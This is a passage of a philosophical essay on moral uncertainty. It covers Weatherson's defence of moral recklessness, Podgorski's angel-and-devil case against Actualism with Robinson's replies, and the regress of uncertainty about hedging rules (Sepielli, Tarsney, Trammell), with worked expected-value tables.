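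The rational reading has an obvious gap, since many people aren't conscientious. The definition of "appropriate" mostly avoids this, because it depends on what a conscientious person would prefer in someone's place. MacAskill and colleagues also accept that conscientiousness is only one thing to assess. Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery although he is convinced that this is wrong. His preferences fit badly with his moral beliefs but well with what actually matters, and MacAskill and colleagues see no need to choose between these two appraisals. Sepielli similarly refuses to add up the orders.

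MacAskill and colleagues also support this further "ought" with the case of Susan's $5 letter from her future self, which they set up to rule out other reasons for buying it. Susan is certain that some form of utilitarianism is true, so on her view moral knowledge has no value for its own sake. She also knows that she will soon forget the episode, so the letter can't improve her later decisions. On the figures used earlier, splitting the drug has an expected choiceworthiness of 73.5. If the letter were sure to be right, following it would have an expected choiceworthiness of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 75. A hedger should therefore buy it as long as $5 matters less than 1.5 units of welfare.

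### Is moral recklessness wrong?

Much of the appeal of a second-level "ought" comes from the thought that ignoring moral risk is reckless. In *Running Risks Morally* (2014), Weatherson replies that moral recklessness isn't wrong. He compares Carla, who is baking a cake for a fundraiser, with Martha, who is choosing between steak and tofu. Carla reaches for an unmarked bottle that probably contains sweetener but might contain arsenic. Martha has studied the arguments about eating meat and concluded, correctly in this example, that it is permissible, but she isn't certain. Both have a safe alternative. Weatherson thinks Carla would act very wrongly by using the bottle, but that Martha does nothing wrong by ordering the steak.

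He admits that this isn't intuitive, but defends it with another comparison. Bruce is nearly certain that his welfare consists of health, happiness and friendship, and he is right. He would rather play video games with friends than visit an art gallery, but he slightly suspects that the pleasures of art are worth more. It doesn't seem irrational for him to play the games. To visit the gallery as a hedge, he would have to care about his welfare as such, whatever that turns out to be, and not just about the things that make it up. Weatherson thinks Martha would need the same strange motive to turn down the steak. This repeats his complaint about moral fetishism, and his opponents can give the same reply.

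Weatherson also objects to the simple principle that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong over one that is definitely permissible. Suppose Martha is sure of this principle and knows what she believes. She thinks that eating meat might be wrong and that eating vegetables definitely isn't, so she can deduce that eating meat is wrong and can't coherently remain unsure about it. This is a good objection to the principle, but the separate "ought" that MacAskill and colleagues defend avoids it. Martha could conclude that it would be inappropriate to eat meat while remaining unsure whether it would be wrong. Weatherson knows that his opponents can amend the principle, and he doesn't try to refute every version.

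He also discusses an example from the philosopher Dan Moller. Frank, the dean of a medical school, can choose between two research plans. Four of the ten members of his ethics committee think that plan A is a moral catastrophe, and everyone thinks that plan B is fine, but plan A involves slightly less paperwork. It seems terrible for Frank to choose plan A. Weatherson agrees, but says that the four dissenters probably know something about the plan's effects that Frank doesn't, which makes this an ordinary risk like Betsy's. If instead everyone knew all the effects and disagreed only about the importance of Kant's categorical imperative, he thinks Frank could ignore the dissenters.

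Other philosophers have the opposite intuition. In a review of MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty*, Rosenqvist (2024) describes neighbours who want to kill some friendly brown rats and are 99.9% certain that rats have no moral standing. They would never put out poison that had a 0.1% risk of killing a child, and Rosenqvist thinks that killing a creature with a 0.1% chance of having moral standing is comparable. The comparison is exact only if a rat with moral standing would matter as much as a child, but a hedger can allow for that by giving the rat less weight. Weatherson would reject the comparison even with that adjustment, and more cases of this kind seem unlikely to persuade either of them.

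### The angel and the devil

Podgorski's *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* (2020) presents a harder test for Actualism, one that doesn't involve recklessness. It describes two versions of Heloise's birthday. In one, an angel brings her a box and says something very good will happen if she opens it. In the other, a devil brings the box and says something very bad will happen if she opens it. Heloise knows that both visitors are honest and understand good and bad perfectly. She should obviously open the angel's box and leave the devil's closed.

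Then Heloise shakes the box and hears a squeal that only two rare creatures make, the azzip and the buzzip. She splits her credence evenly between two theories of value. On Theory A, which is true, releasing an azzip is worth 1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. Theory B reverses the numbers. The angel's box must therefore contain an azzip if Theory A is true and a buzzip if Theory B is true, while the devil's box must contain the other creature in each case. Since Heloise can't tell which theory is true, she gives each creature a 50% chance of being in the box, whoever brought it.

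An Actualist who maximizes expected value combines these non-moral credences with the true theory and gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 for opening either box. Leaving a box closed is worth 0. So Heloise should refuse the angel's present, although she knows that opening it would be better. Changing her attitude to risk won't help. Her credences about the contents are the same in both versions, so a theory based only on those credences and the moral truth can't treat the boxes differently.

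As usually stated, most hedging rules fail in the same way, because they consider moral and non-moral credences separately. But Podgorski shows that hedgers can easily fix this. When they work out what a theory recommends, they should use the credences Heloise would have if that theory were true.

| Method | Value of opening the angel's present | Value of opening the devil's present |
|---|---|---|
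| True theory, overall credences | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hedging, overall credences | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hedging, credences conditional on each theory | 1 | −2 |

He notes that Sepielli's 2009 rule already gets these cases right. Harman's exception doesn't rescue Actualism, because Heloise's moral credences have already been counted as evidence, and the result was an even split between the two creatures.

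Harman had noticed a similar problem. In a footnote, an oracle tells Arthur that he is morally required to push a green button. Arthur has many bad moral views, so he infers that the button does one of several things that are in fact wrong. Actualism implies that he shouldn't push it, even though the oracle is right. Harman accepts this and suggests that it will seem less strange if we remember that Arthur is to blame for his bad moral views. Heloise, however, is only unsure and has no false moral views to be blamed for.

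The $5 letter case has the same structure. Suppose chimpanzees count fully, and Susan is certain the letter is right but thinks it equally likely to support either view. Buying the letter and following it then has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75 on the true theory, even before subtracting the $5, while splitting the drug has a value of 98. An Actualist who calculates this way must advise Susan against reading the letter because it might lead her to neglect the chimpanzee, even though she is certain that it will lead her to do the right thing.

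Podgorski considers three replies open to people like Harman. One is to accept the result and say that Heloise should care about things like suffering, not about goodness as such. He thinks this is their best reply, but he can change the example so that Heloise knows that opening the devil's box would be unfair or harmful, and caring about unfairness or harm isn't fetishistic.

They could also use Heloise's credences conditional on the true moral theory. This handles both presents but fails elsewhere. Suppose that hedonistic utilitarianism is true. Tom believes it, but his friend Huck is confident that property rights are inviolable. Tom wants to steal a book that they both think contains the moral truth. He will be pleased if it agrees with him and will go on a rampage if it doesn't. Huck expects the rampage, since he thinks Tom is wrong. But conditional on utilitarianism, he expects the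 book to agree with Tom, so this proposal implies that he should help steal it, even though he thinks that doing so is wrong and likely to cause misery.

Finally, they could say that nobody is ever rationally uncertain about morality. Podgorski finds this incredible, given how hard ethics is.

### Can Actualists escape?

Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?* (2022), thinks Actualists can answer him more simply. Heloise knows what the angel said and that the angel is trustworthy, which is enough to give opening the box a value of 1 without her having to think about azzips.

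Robinson compares the case to one in which a friend, who gives you a pie you'd like 90% of the time, offers you either an azzi pie or a buzzi pie. One kind is delicious, worth 1, and the other explodes with ink, worth −2, but you don't know which is which. Given your friend's record, eating the pie is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. If you ignored that record and gave the two kinds even odds, you would get −0.5 and refuse. Robinson thinks Podgorski's calculation leaves out the angel in the same way.

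I'm not convinced by the comparison, one might say on Podgorski's behalf, because everything you know about the friend is non-moral.

Heloise learns from the angel that opening the box would be good. An Actualist can get a value of 1 from that only by relying on Heloise's moral belief and ignoring that she is evenly divided over what is inside. Robinson grants that the angel's honesty and message together imply a moral claim, and says that the answer then depends on what it means for a kind of uncertainty to be relevant.

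Robinson then gives cases that are harder for Actualists. In one, someone must deliver an urgent message to Zoe, a saintly friend who spends Saturdays on whatever cause is worthiest. If relieving poverty matters most, she is probably at a homeless shelter. If relationships matter most, she is probably helping her new neighbours move in. The messenger should go where Zoe is likely to be, but that estimate depends on the messenger's moral credences, so they affect what the messenger should do. Robinson answers that the credences aren't relevant in the relevant sense, because the best procedure for deciding where to go uses only the estimate of where Zoe is. Harman hardly needs this answer, since her exception already covers moral beliefs that are evidence about non-moral facts.

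Tia's case is more troublesome. She is unsure whether she may give her child a serum that would double the child's IQ, and she believes that a new superintelligent AI would truthfully tell her which moral theory is correct. What the AI would answer looks like a non-moral fact, but if Actualists let Tia weigh the possible answers by their probability, she will in effect be hedging between moral theories. To avoid this, Robinson classifies uncertainty by its source, so doubt about the AI's answer counts as moral when it results from doubt about a fundamental moral fact.

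Robinson also defends Actualists against the case of Sophie, who can't tell whether her doubts about eating chicken are moral or factual. If they turned out to be moral, her duty under Actualism would depend on the moral truth, which she still wouldn't know, so she might have no reason to go to great lengths to find out which kind of doubts they are. Robinson concludes that Actualism is coherent but doesn't argue that it is true. Actualists must admit that moral doubts can change what a person ought to do by changing what she expects to find in the world, but they can still deny that she should ever hedge between moral theories.

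## Does uncertainty about how to hedge lead to an endless regress?

Someone who can't decide between moral theories can turn to a rule for moral uncertainty, such as maximizing expected choiceworthiness. But she may doubt the rule too. Some philosophers think she should act on the theory she finds most likely, and the two rules conflict whenever enough is at stake according to a less likely theory. To choose between them, she needs another rule for uncertainty about rules. She may well doubt that one too, and then she needs yet another. If her doubts continue at every level, she never reaches a rule that settles what to do.

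Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, treats the regress as one of the most serious worries about his view. MacAskill and colleagues cite Weatherson for the argument and add "see also" Harman and Sepielli. Harman's 2015 chapter sets out no regress argument, but Weatherson says that much of his discussion draws on what she argues about norms that depend on the agent's own views. Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress* (2024), finds the worry as early as Lockhart's 2000 book.

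The regress is especially awkward for Sepielli because of his reason for rejecting Actualism. He thinks nobody can be guided by a norm while consciously doubting it, so Actualism can't help a person who doesn't know which moral theory is true. By the same reasoning, his own rule can't help a person who doubts it. And since a best try has to be something she is certain about, she has no best try if she is uncertain at every level. Sepielli admits that this possibility makes his project look pointless, though he thinks that conclusion is too pessimistic.

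Weatherson describes how someone with four options could get stuck. The right option, A, strikes her as horrible. She divides her credence among three moral theories, which rate the other options as follows. A score of 0 means the option is permissible, and a negative score means it is wrong.

| Option | Theory X (50%) | Theory Y (10%) | Theory Z (40%) | Chance of being permissible | Expected value |
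|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 60% | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 50% | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 40% | −1 |

(Weatherson gives D an expected value of −2, but the scores yield −1. The ranking is the same either way.)

She reads Lockhart, who would have her choose the option most likely to be permissible, which is B. Then she reads Sepielli, who would have her choose the one with the highest expected value, which is D. Working out which philosopher is right looks as hard as the moral question she started with. So she makes up her own rule, which is to avoid any option that a plausible rule ranks last. She therefore chooses C, which neither Lockhart nor Sepielli would have recommended.

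### When the rules agree

Sepielli's main answer is that a person can doubt every rule and still become certain what to do. His example is abstract, but it fits a choice about eating meat. Suppose a person finds one moral theory slightly more likely than another. The likelier theory slightly favours eating the meat, and the other strongly favours abstaining. She will eat the meat if she acts on the likelier theory and abstain if she hedges. She isn't sure which rule is correct, but she is far more confident in hedging. Sepielli gives no figure for her confidence, so let's say it is 80%.

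She now needs a way to choose between the rules, and she can take the same two approaches. She could follow the rule she thinks is more likely to be right, which is hedging, and abstain. Or she could hedge between the rules, which requires knowing how much is at stake under each. Sepielli supposes that the stakes are equal, with each rule giving +10 to the option it favours and −10 to the other.

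| Option | Value if she should act on the likelier theory (20%) | Value if she should hedge (80%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the meat | +10 | −10 | −6 |
| Abstain | −10 | +10 | +6 |

Hedging between the rules also leads to abstaining. She still doesn't know which approach is correct at either level, but at the higher level it no longer matters. Tarsney adds that if she is certain that at least one of several norms is true, and all of them permit abstaining, that certainty is enough to permit her to abstain. She doesn't need a further rule that she should respect unanimity.

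The agreement depends on the numbers, though. At 80% confidence in hedging, the two higher approaches give different answers if the rival rule has more than four times as much at stake. If the rival rule assigned +50 to eating the meat and −50 to abstaining, eating would average +2 and abstaining −2, so she would have to go up another level. Sepielli thinks there are good reasons to treat the stakes as roughly equal, but he doesn't give them in this discussion. The example also raises the problem of the missing exchange rate again, since she has to compare how bad it is to break one rule for moral uncertainty with how bad it is to break another.

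Sepielli concedes that agreement is harder to reach when there are more options and more rules. Versions of hedging differ in how much they penalize risk, and abstaining from meat could mean eating any of dozens of different dinners. He replies that people don't usually draw such fine distinctions when they deliberate. He says he thinks about moral uncertainty "probably to an unhealthy degree" and still sorts his choices into eating meat and not eating it. This may be true of most people, but it would be strange if thinking more carefully about her options left a person without guidance.

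Sepielli's fallback is a partial ranking. Suppose that someone has six options and that, at some level, every rule she takes seriously ranks the same two above the other four, though the rules may disagree about everything else. Sepielli says that an act can be guided relative to one alternative and unguided relative to another, so she has guidance in choosing either of the top two over the other four, but not in choosing between the top two. This seems sensible for many real decisions, but it isn't always available. In Weatherson's example, Lockhart's rule ranks the options B, C, D, and Sepielli's ranks them D, C, B. The two rules don't agree about any pair, so she would again have to hope for more agreement among the rules at a higher level.

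### Approaching a fixed point

Tarsney discusses a mathematical result by Trammell that gives conditions under which the rules must eventually agree. At each level, the person may take only finitely many rules seriously. Every rule must give each option a value on a shared numerical scale. Each rule must also be a compromise, so the value it gives an option must lie strictly between the lowest and highest values the option has one level down, unless those are already equal.

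An example shows why this works. Suppose an act is worth 0 on one moral theory and 100 on another, and the two theories are equally likely. The act is worth 50 under the averaging rule. Under a more cautious rule, its value is the midpoint between the average and the lowest value, which is 25. Now suppose someone gives 80% credence to averaging and 20% to caution, and does the same at every higher level. At the next level, the averaging rule gives 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 25 = 45, and the cautious rule gives the midpoint between 45 and 25, which is 35.

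| Level | Averaging rule | Cautious rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| 3 | 43 | 39 | 4 |
| 4 | 42.2 | 40.6 | 1.6 |

The gap between the columns shrinks by 60% at each level, and both columns approach about 41.7. If her only alternative is worth 40 on both moral theories, the two rules disagree at the first three levels about what she should do and agree at the fourth. If it were worth exactly 41⅔, they would disagree at every numbered level. Trammell's conditions guarantee agreement only at "transfinite" levels, which come after all the numbered ones. She can use algebra to find the limit without working through the levels one at a time, but she needs to be certain that the conditions hold.

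That is a lot to be certain of. Acting on the likeliest theory means using that theory's values and ignoring the rest, so it isn't a compromise. The result therefore doesn't cover even Sepielli's own example, though the rules happen to agree there. Suppose we replace the cautious rule in the table with one that always takes the lowest value. That rule gives the act a value of 0 at every level, while the averaging rule's figure falls from 50 to 40 to 32 and eventually towards 0. A 20% credence in extreme caution then determines the act's final value. Tarsney also points out that many moral theories don't give numerical values or don't rank every option, and that an ideal thinker should probably take infinitely many rules seriously. He considers the result important but not a general solution.

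### Running out of doubts

The regress can also end when the person stops having conscious doubts. Sepielli distinguishes the feeling of not knowing which way to turn from the mild uncertainty people have about anything they wouldn't bet their lives on. He can play an A7 chord on a guitar without thinking about it, even though he wouldn't stake his life on knowing what its strings are, whereas on a banjo he has to think. Similarly, a person might find at some level of the regress that a rule just seems right, and act on it.

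In *Should You Look Before You Leap?*, Sepielli finds this unsatisfying. Taking a leap of faith is morally risky, and the risk doesn't go away just because the person no longer feels uncertain. He settles for the modest claim that it is better to leap when unsure about the rules than when unsure about ordinary morality, and better still to leap a level higher. He doesn't claim that this removes the recklessness altogether.

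MacAskill and colleagues are less worried, because they doubt that anyone is uncertain at every level. Even if a person could perhaps have doubts at any given level, it doesn't follow that she could have doubts at all of them at once, just as it doesn't follow from the fact that any runner might win a race that they could all win. They call this mistake a scope fallacy. They also question whether a person really could have doubts at any given level. If doubt about morality is level 1 and doubt about how to handle it is level 2, they say it is already tricky to work out what a doubt at level 4 would mean.

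They offer a procedure for people whose doubts end at some level. If someone isn't uncertain about morality, she should follow the moral theory. If she is uncertain about morality but not about the rule for moral uncertainty, she should follow that rule, and so on up to the first level where she has no doubts. She needn't be certain of the rule at that level. Someone who has never considered the rule also has no doubts about it, so the procedure applies to almost everyone. But a person who has never thought about a rule isn't being guided by it in Sepielli's sense, so the procedure may correctly identify what she should do without helping her do it.

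They admit in a footnote that the recipe gives no answer to agents who are uncertain all the way up. They also credit Tarsney with noticing that, under the recipe, nobody can act on a rule she has considered but is only 99% sure of. They leave both repairs for another occasion. In their defence, the problem isn't peculiar to moral uncertainty. Anyone who thinks that choices can be rational has to say what people should do when they are unsure what makes a choice rational. Actualists face this problem too, since Barbara, the police officer at the shooting range, might know the odds that a cleaner is behind the targets but not know how cautious to be given those odds.

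### A rule that binds people who doubt it

Tarsney doesn't think human limitations are a good way to end the regress. He imagines an "unbounded" agent who can do any amount of reasoning instantly, and so can understand doubts at any level, but who has no special insight into moral truth. Suppose a norm applies to her only if she is certain of it, or if some higher norm that applies to her allows her to act despite her doubts. Suppose also that she ought to be at least slightly unsure, at every level, whether any given act is permissible. Then no norm ever permits her to do anything. Tarsney thinks this is absurd and concludes that at least one norm must apply to people whether or not they believe it.

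This version avoids the scope fallacy because Tarsney claims that doubt is required at every level, not just possible at each. A critic might say that the claim seems plausible only in a weak form, since some rules are very hard to doubt. Tarsney defends it by observing that we have much less to go on in ethics than in physics, where nobody expects certainty. He also doesn't need so strong a claim. He thinks that even if it were a mistake to have doubts at every level, the penalty shouldn't be "total practical paralysis". It would be odd if ordinary people had to take account of doubts that a far more capable thinker could ignore.

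He has a simpler argument for the same conclusion. Suppose a norm could require something of a person only if she were at least 50% confident that it was required. Someone who was 47% confident could then work out that she was certainly not required to do it. People's opinions would determine what rationality demands of them, so they could never be wrong about it. But people can be wrong about this, so some norms must apply even to those who reject them.

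Tarsney proposes the enkratic principle as the norm that applies regardless. Roughly, the principle is that people should act in line with their beliefs about what they ought to do. In its narrowest form, if someone is certain that she has most reason to do something, it requires her to do it. He extends it to uncertainty by requiring people to maximize expected choiceworthiness, because he thinks they should respond both to how likely a reason is to exist and to how strong it would be. This is a rule about moral uncertainty, so it belongs to the second level, and the regress stops there.

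Suppose that B, who is 90% sure that an act is a small duty and 10% sure that it is gravely wrong, also believes that people should always act on the moral theory they find most likely. On Tarsney's view, B should still refrain if the grave wrong is bad enough. Only B's beliefs about what there is reason to do count, and these include B's moral doubts. B's view about how to handle those doubts is a belief about rationality, and believing that an act is rational isn't the same as believing that there is a reason to do it. Tarsney can accept that there are reasons to be rational. If B believed in such reasons, they would be included in the calculation too.

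### How much does this concede?

With this solution, Tarsney concedes Weatherson's point from ten years earlier that "every theorist has to be a little bit externalist". Externalism here is the view that some norms apply to people whatever they believe about those norms. Bentham judges people who reject utilitarianism by a standard they don't accept, and Sepielli does the same to people who reject hedging. MacAskill and colleagues agree that no theory can avoid this. Even a rule telling people to handle moral uncertainty however they see fit would apply to people who reject that rule.

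Harman makes the much stronger claim that moral credences themselves usually make no difference to what people should do. The regress argument does not require this. If the enkratic principle is binding, Bob's 10% credence that it would be gravely wrong to teach his daughter to drive still counts against teaching her. Harman would find this just as objectionable as before.

But the concession weakens one of the arguments against Harman. Sepielli complained that Actualism is useless to someone who doesn't know which moral theory is true. Tarsney's principle is useless in the same way to someone who doesn't know whether to accept it. Tarsney himself isn't sure of its exact form. He uses expected choiceworthiness for simplicity but is inclined to prefer a weaker rule, which forbids an option only when some other option is at least as likely to reach any given level of choiceworthiness and more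 likely to reach some level. He can only tell someone torn between the two versions to follow the correct one, which is what Actualists say about moral theories.

Defenders of hedging therefore need another reason to let people's moral beliefs matter but not their beliefs about rationality. Tarsney relies mainly on cases like the angel's present to Heloise. He argues that his own principle can't go wrong in the same way, because whatever it requires is rational if the principle is true. It might require an act that someone falsely believes is irrational, but not one that she correctly believes is irrational. This is an advantage if Heloise's case succeeds against Actualism, but Robinson disputes that it does.

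If every theory has to impose some standard, Weatherson would prefer one about what is valuable in the world to "a technical standard about resolving moral uncertainty". He can still accept something like the narrow enkratic principle. He thinks a person who eats meat while almost sure that it is wrong is a hypocrite, even if she turns out to be mistaken, and whatever she thinks hypocrisy is. But he denies that it is hypocritical to do something one merely suspects is worse, and Tarsney's extension to uncertainty would condemn doing so when the stakes are high.

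He supports this with a case adapted from the philosopher Lara Buchak. Annie gets evidence that makes her slightly more suspicious that her brother Jack did something horrible. She wouldn't value their relationship if he had done it, but she is still fairly sure that he is innocent, and she values the relationship as much as ever. Weatherson concludes that what people value needn't shift with every small change in their credences. That seems right about Annie's feelings, but it is less clear that it tells us how she should act. If Jack offered to look after her children, even a slight suspicion might be a good reason to say no. Weatherson could accept that, since her doubt is about what Jack did and not about morality, so the case doesn't strengthen either his position or Tarsney's.
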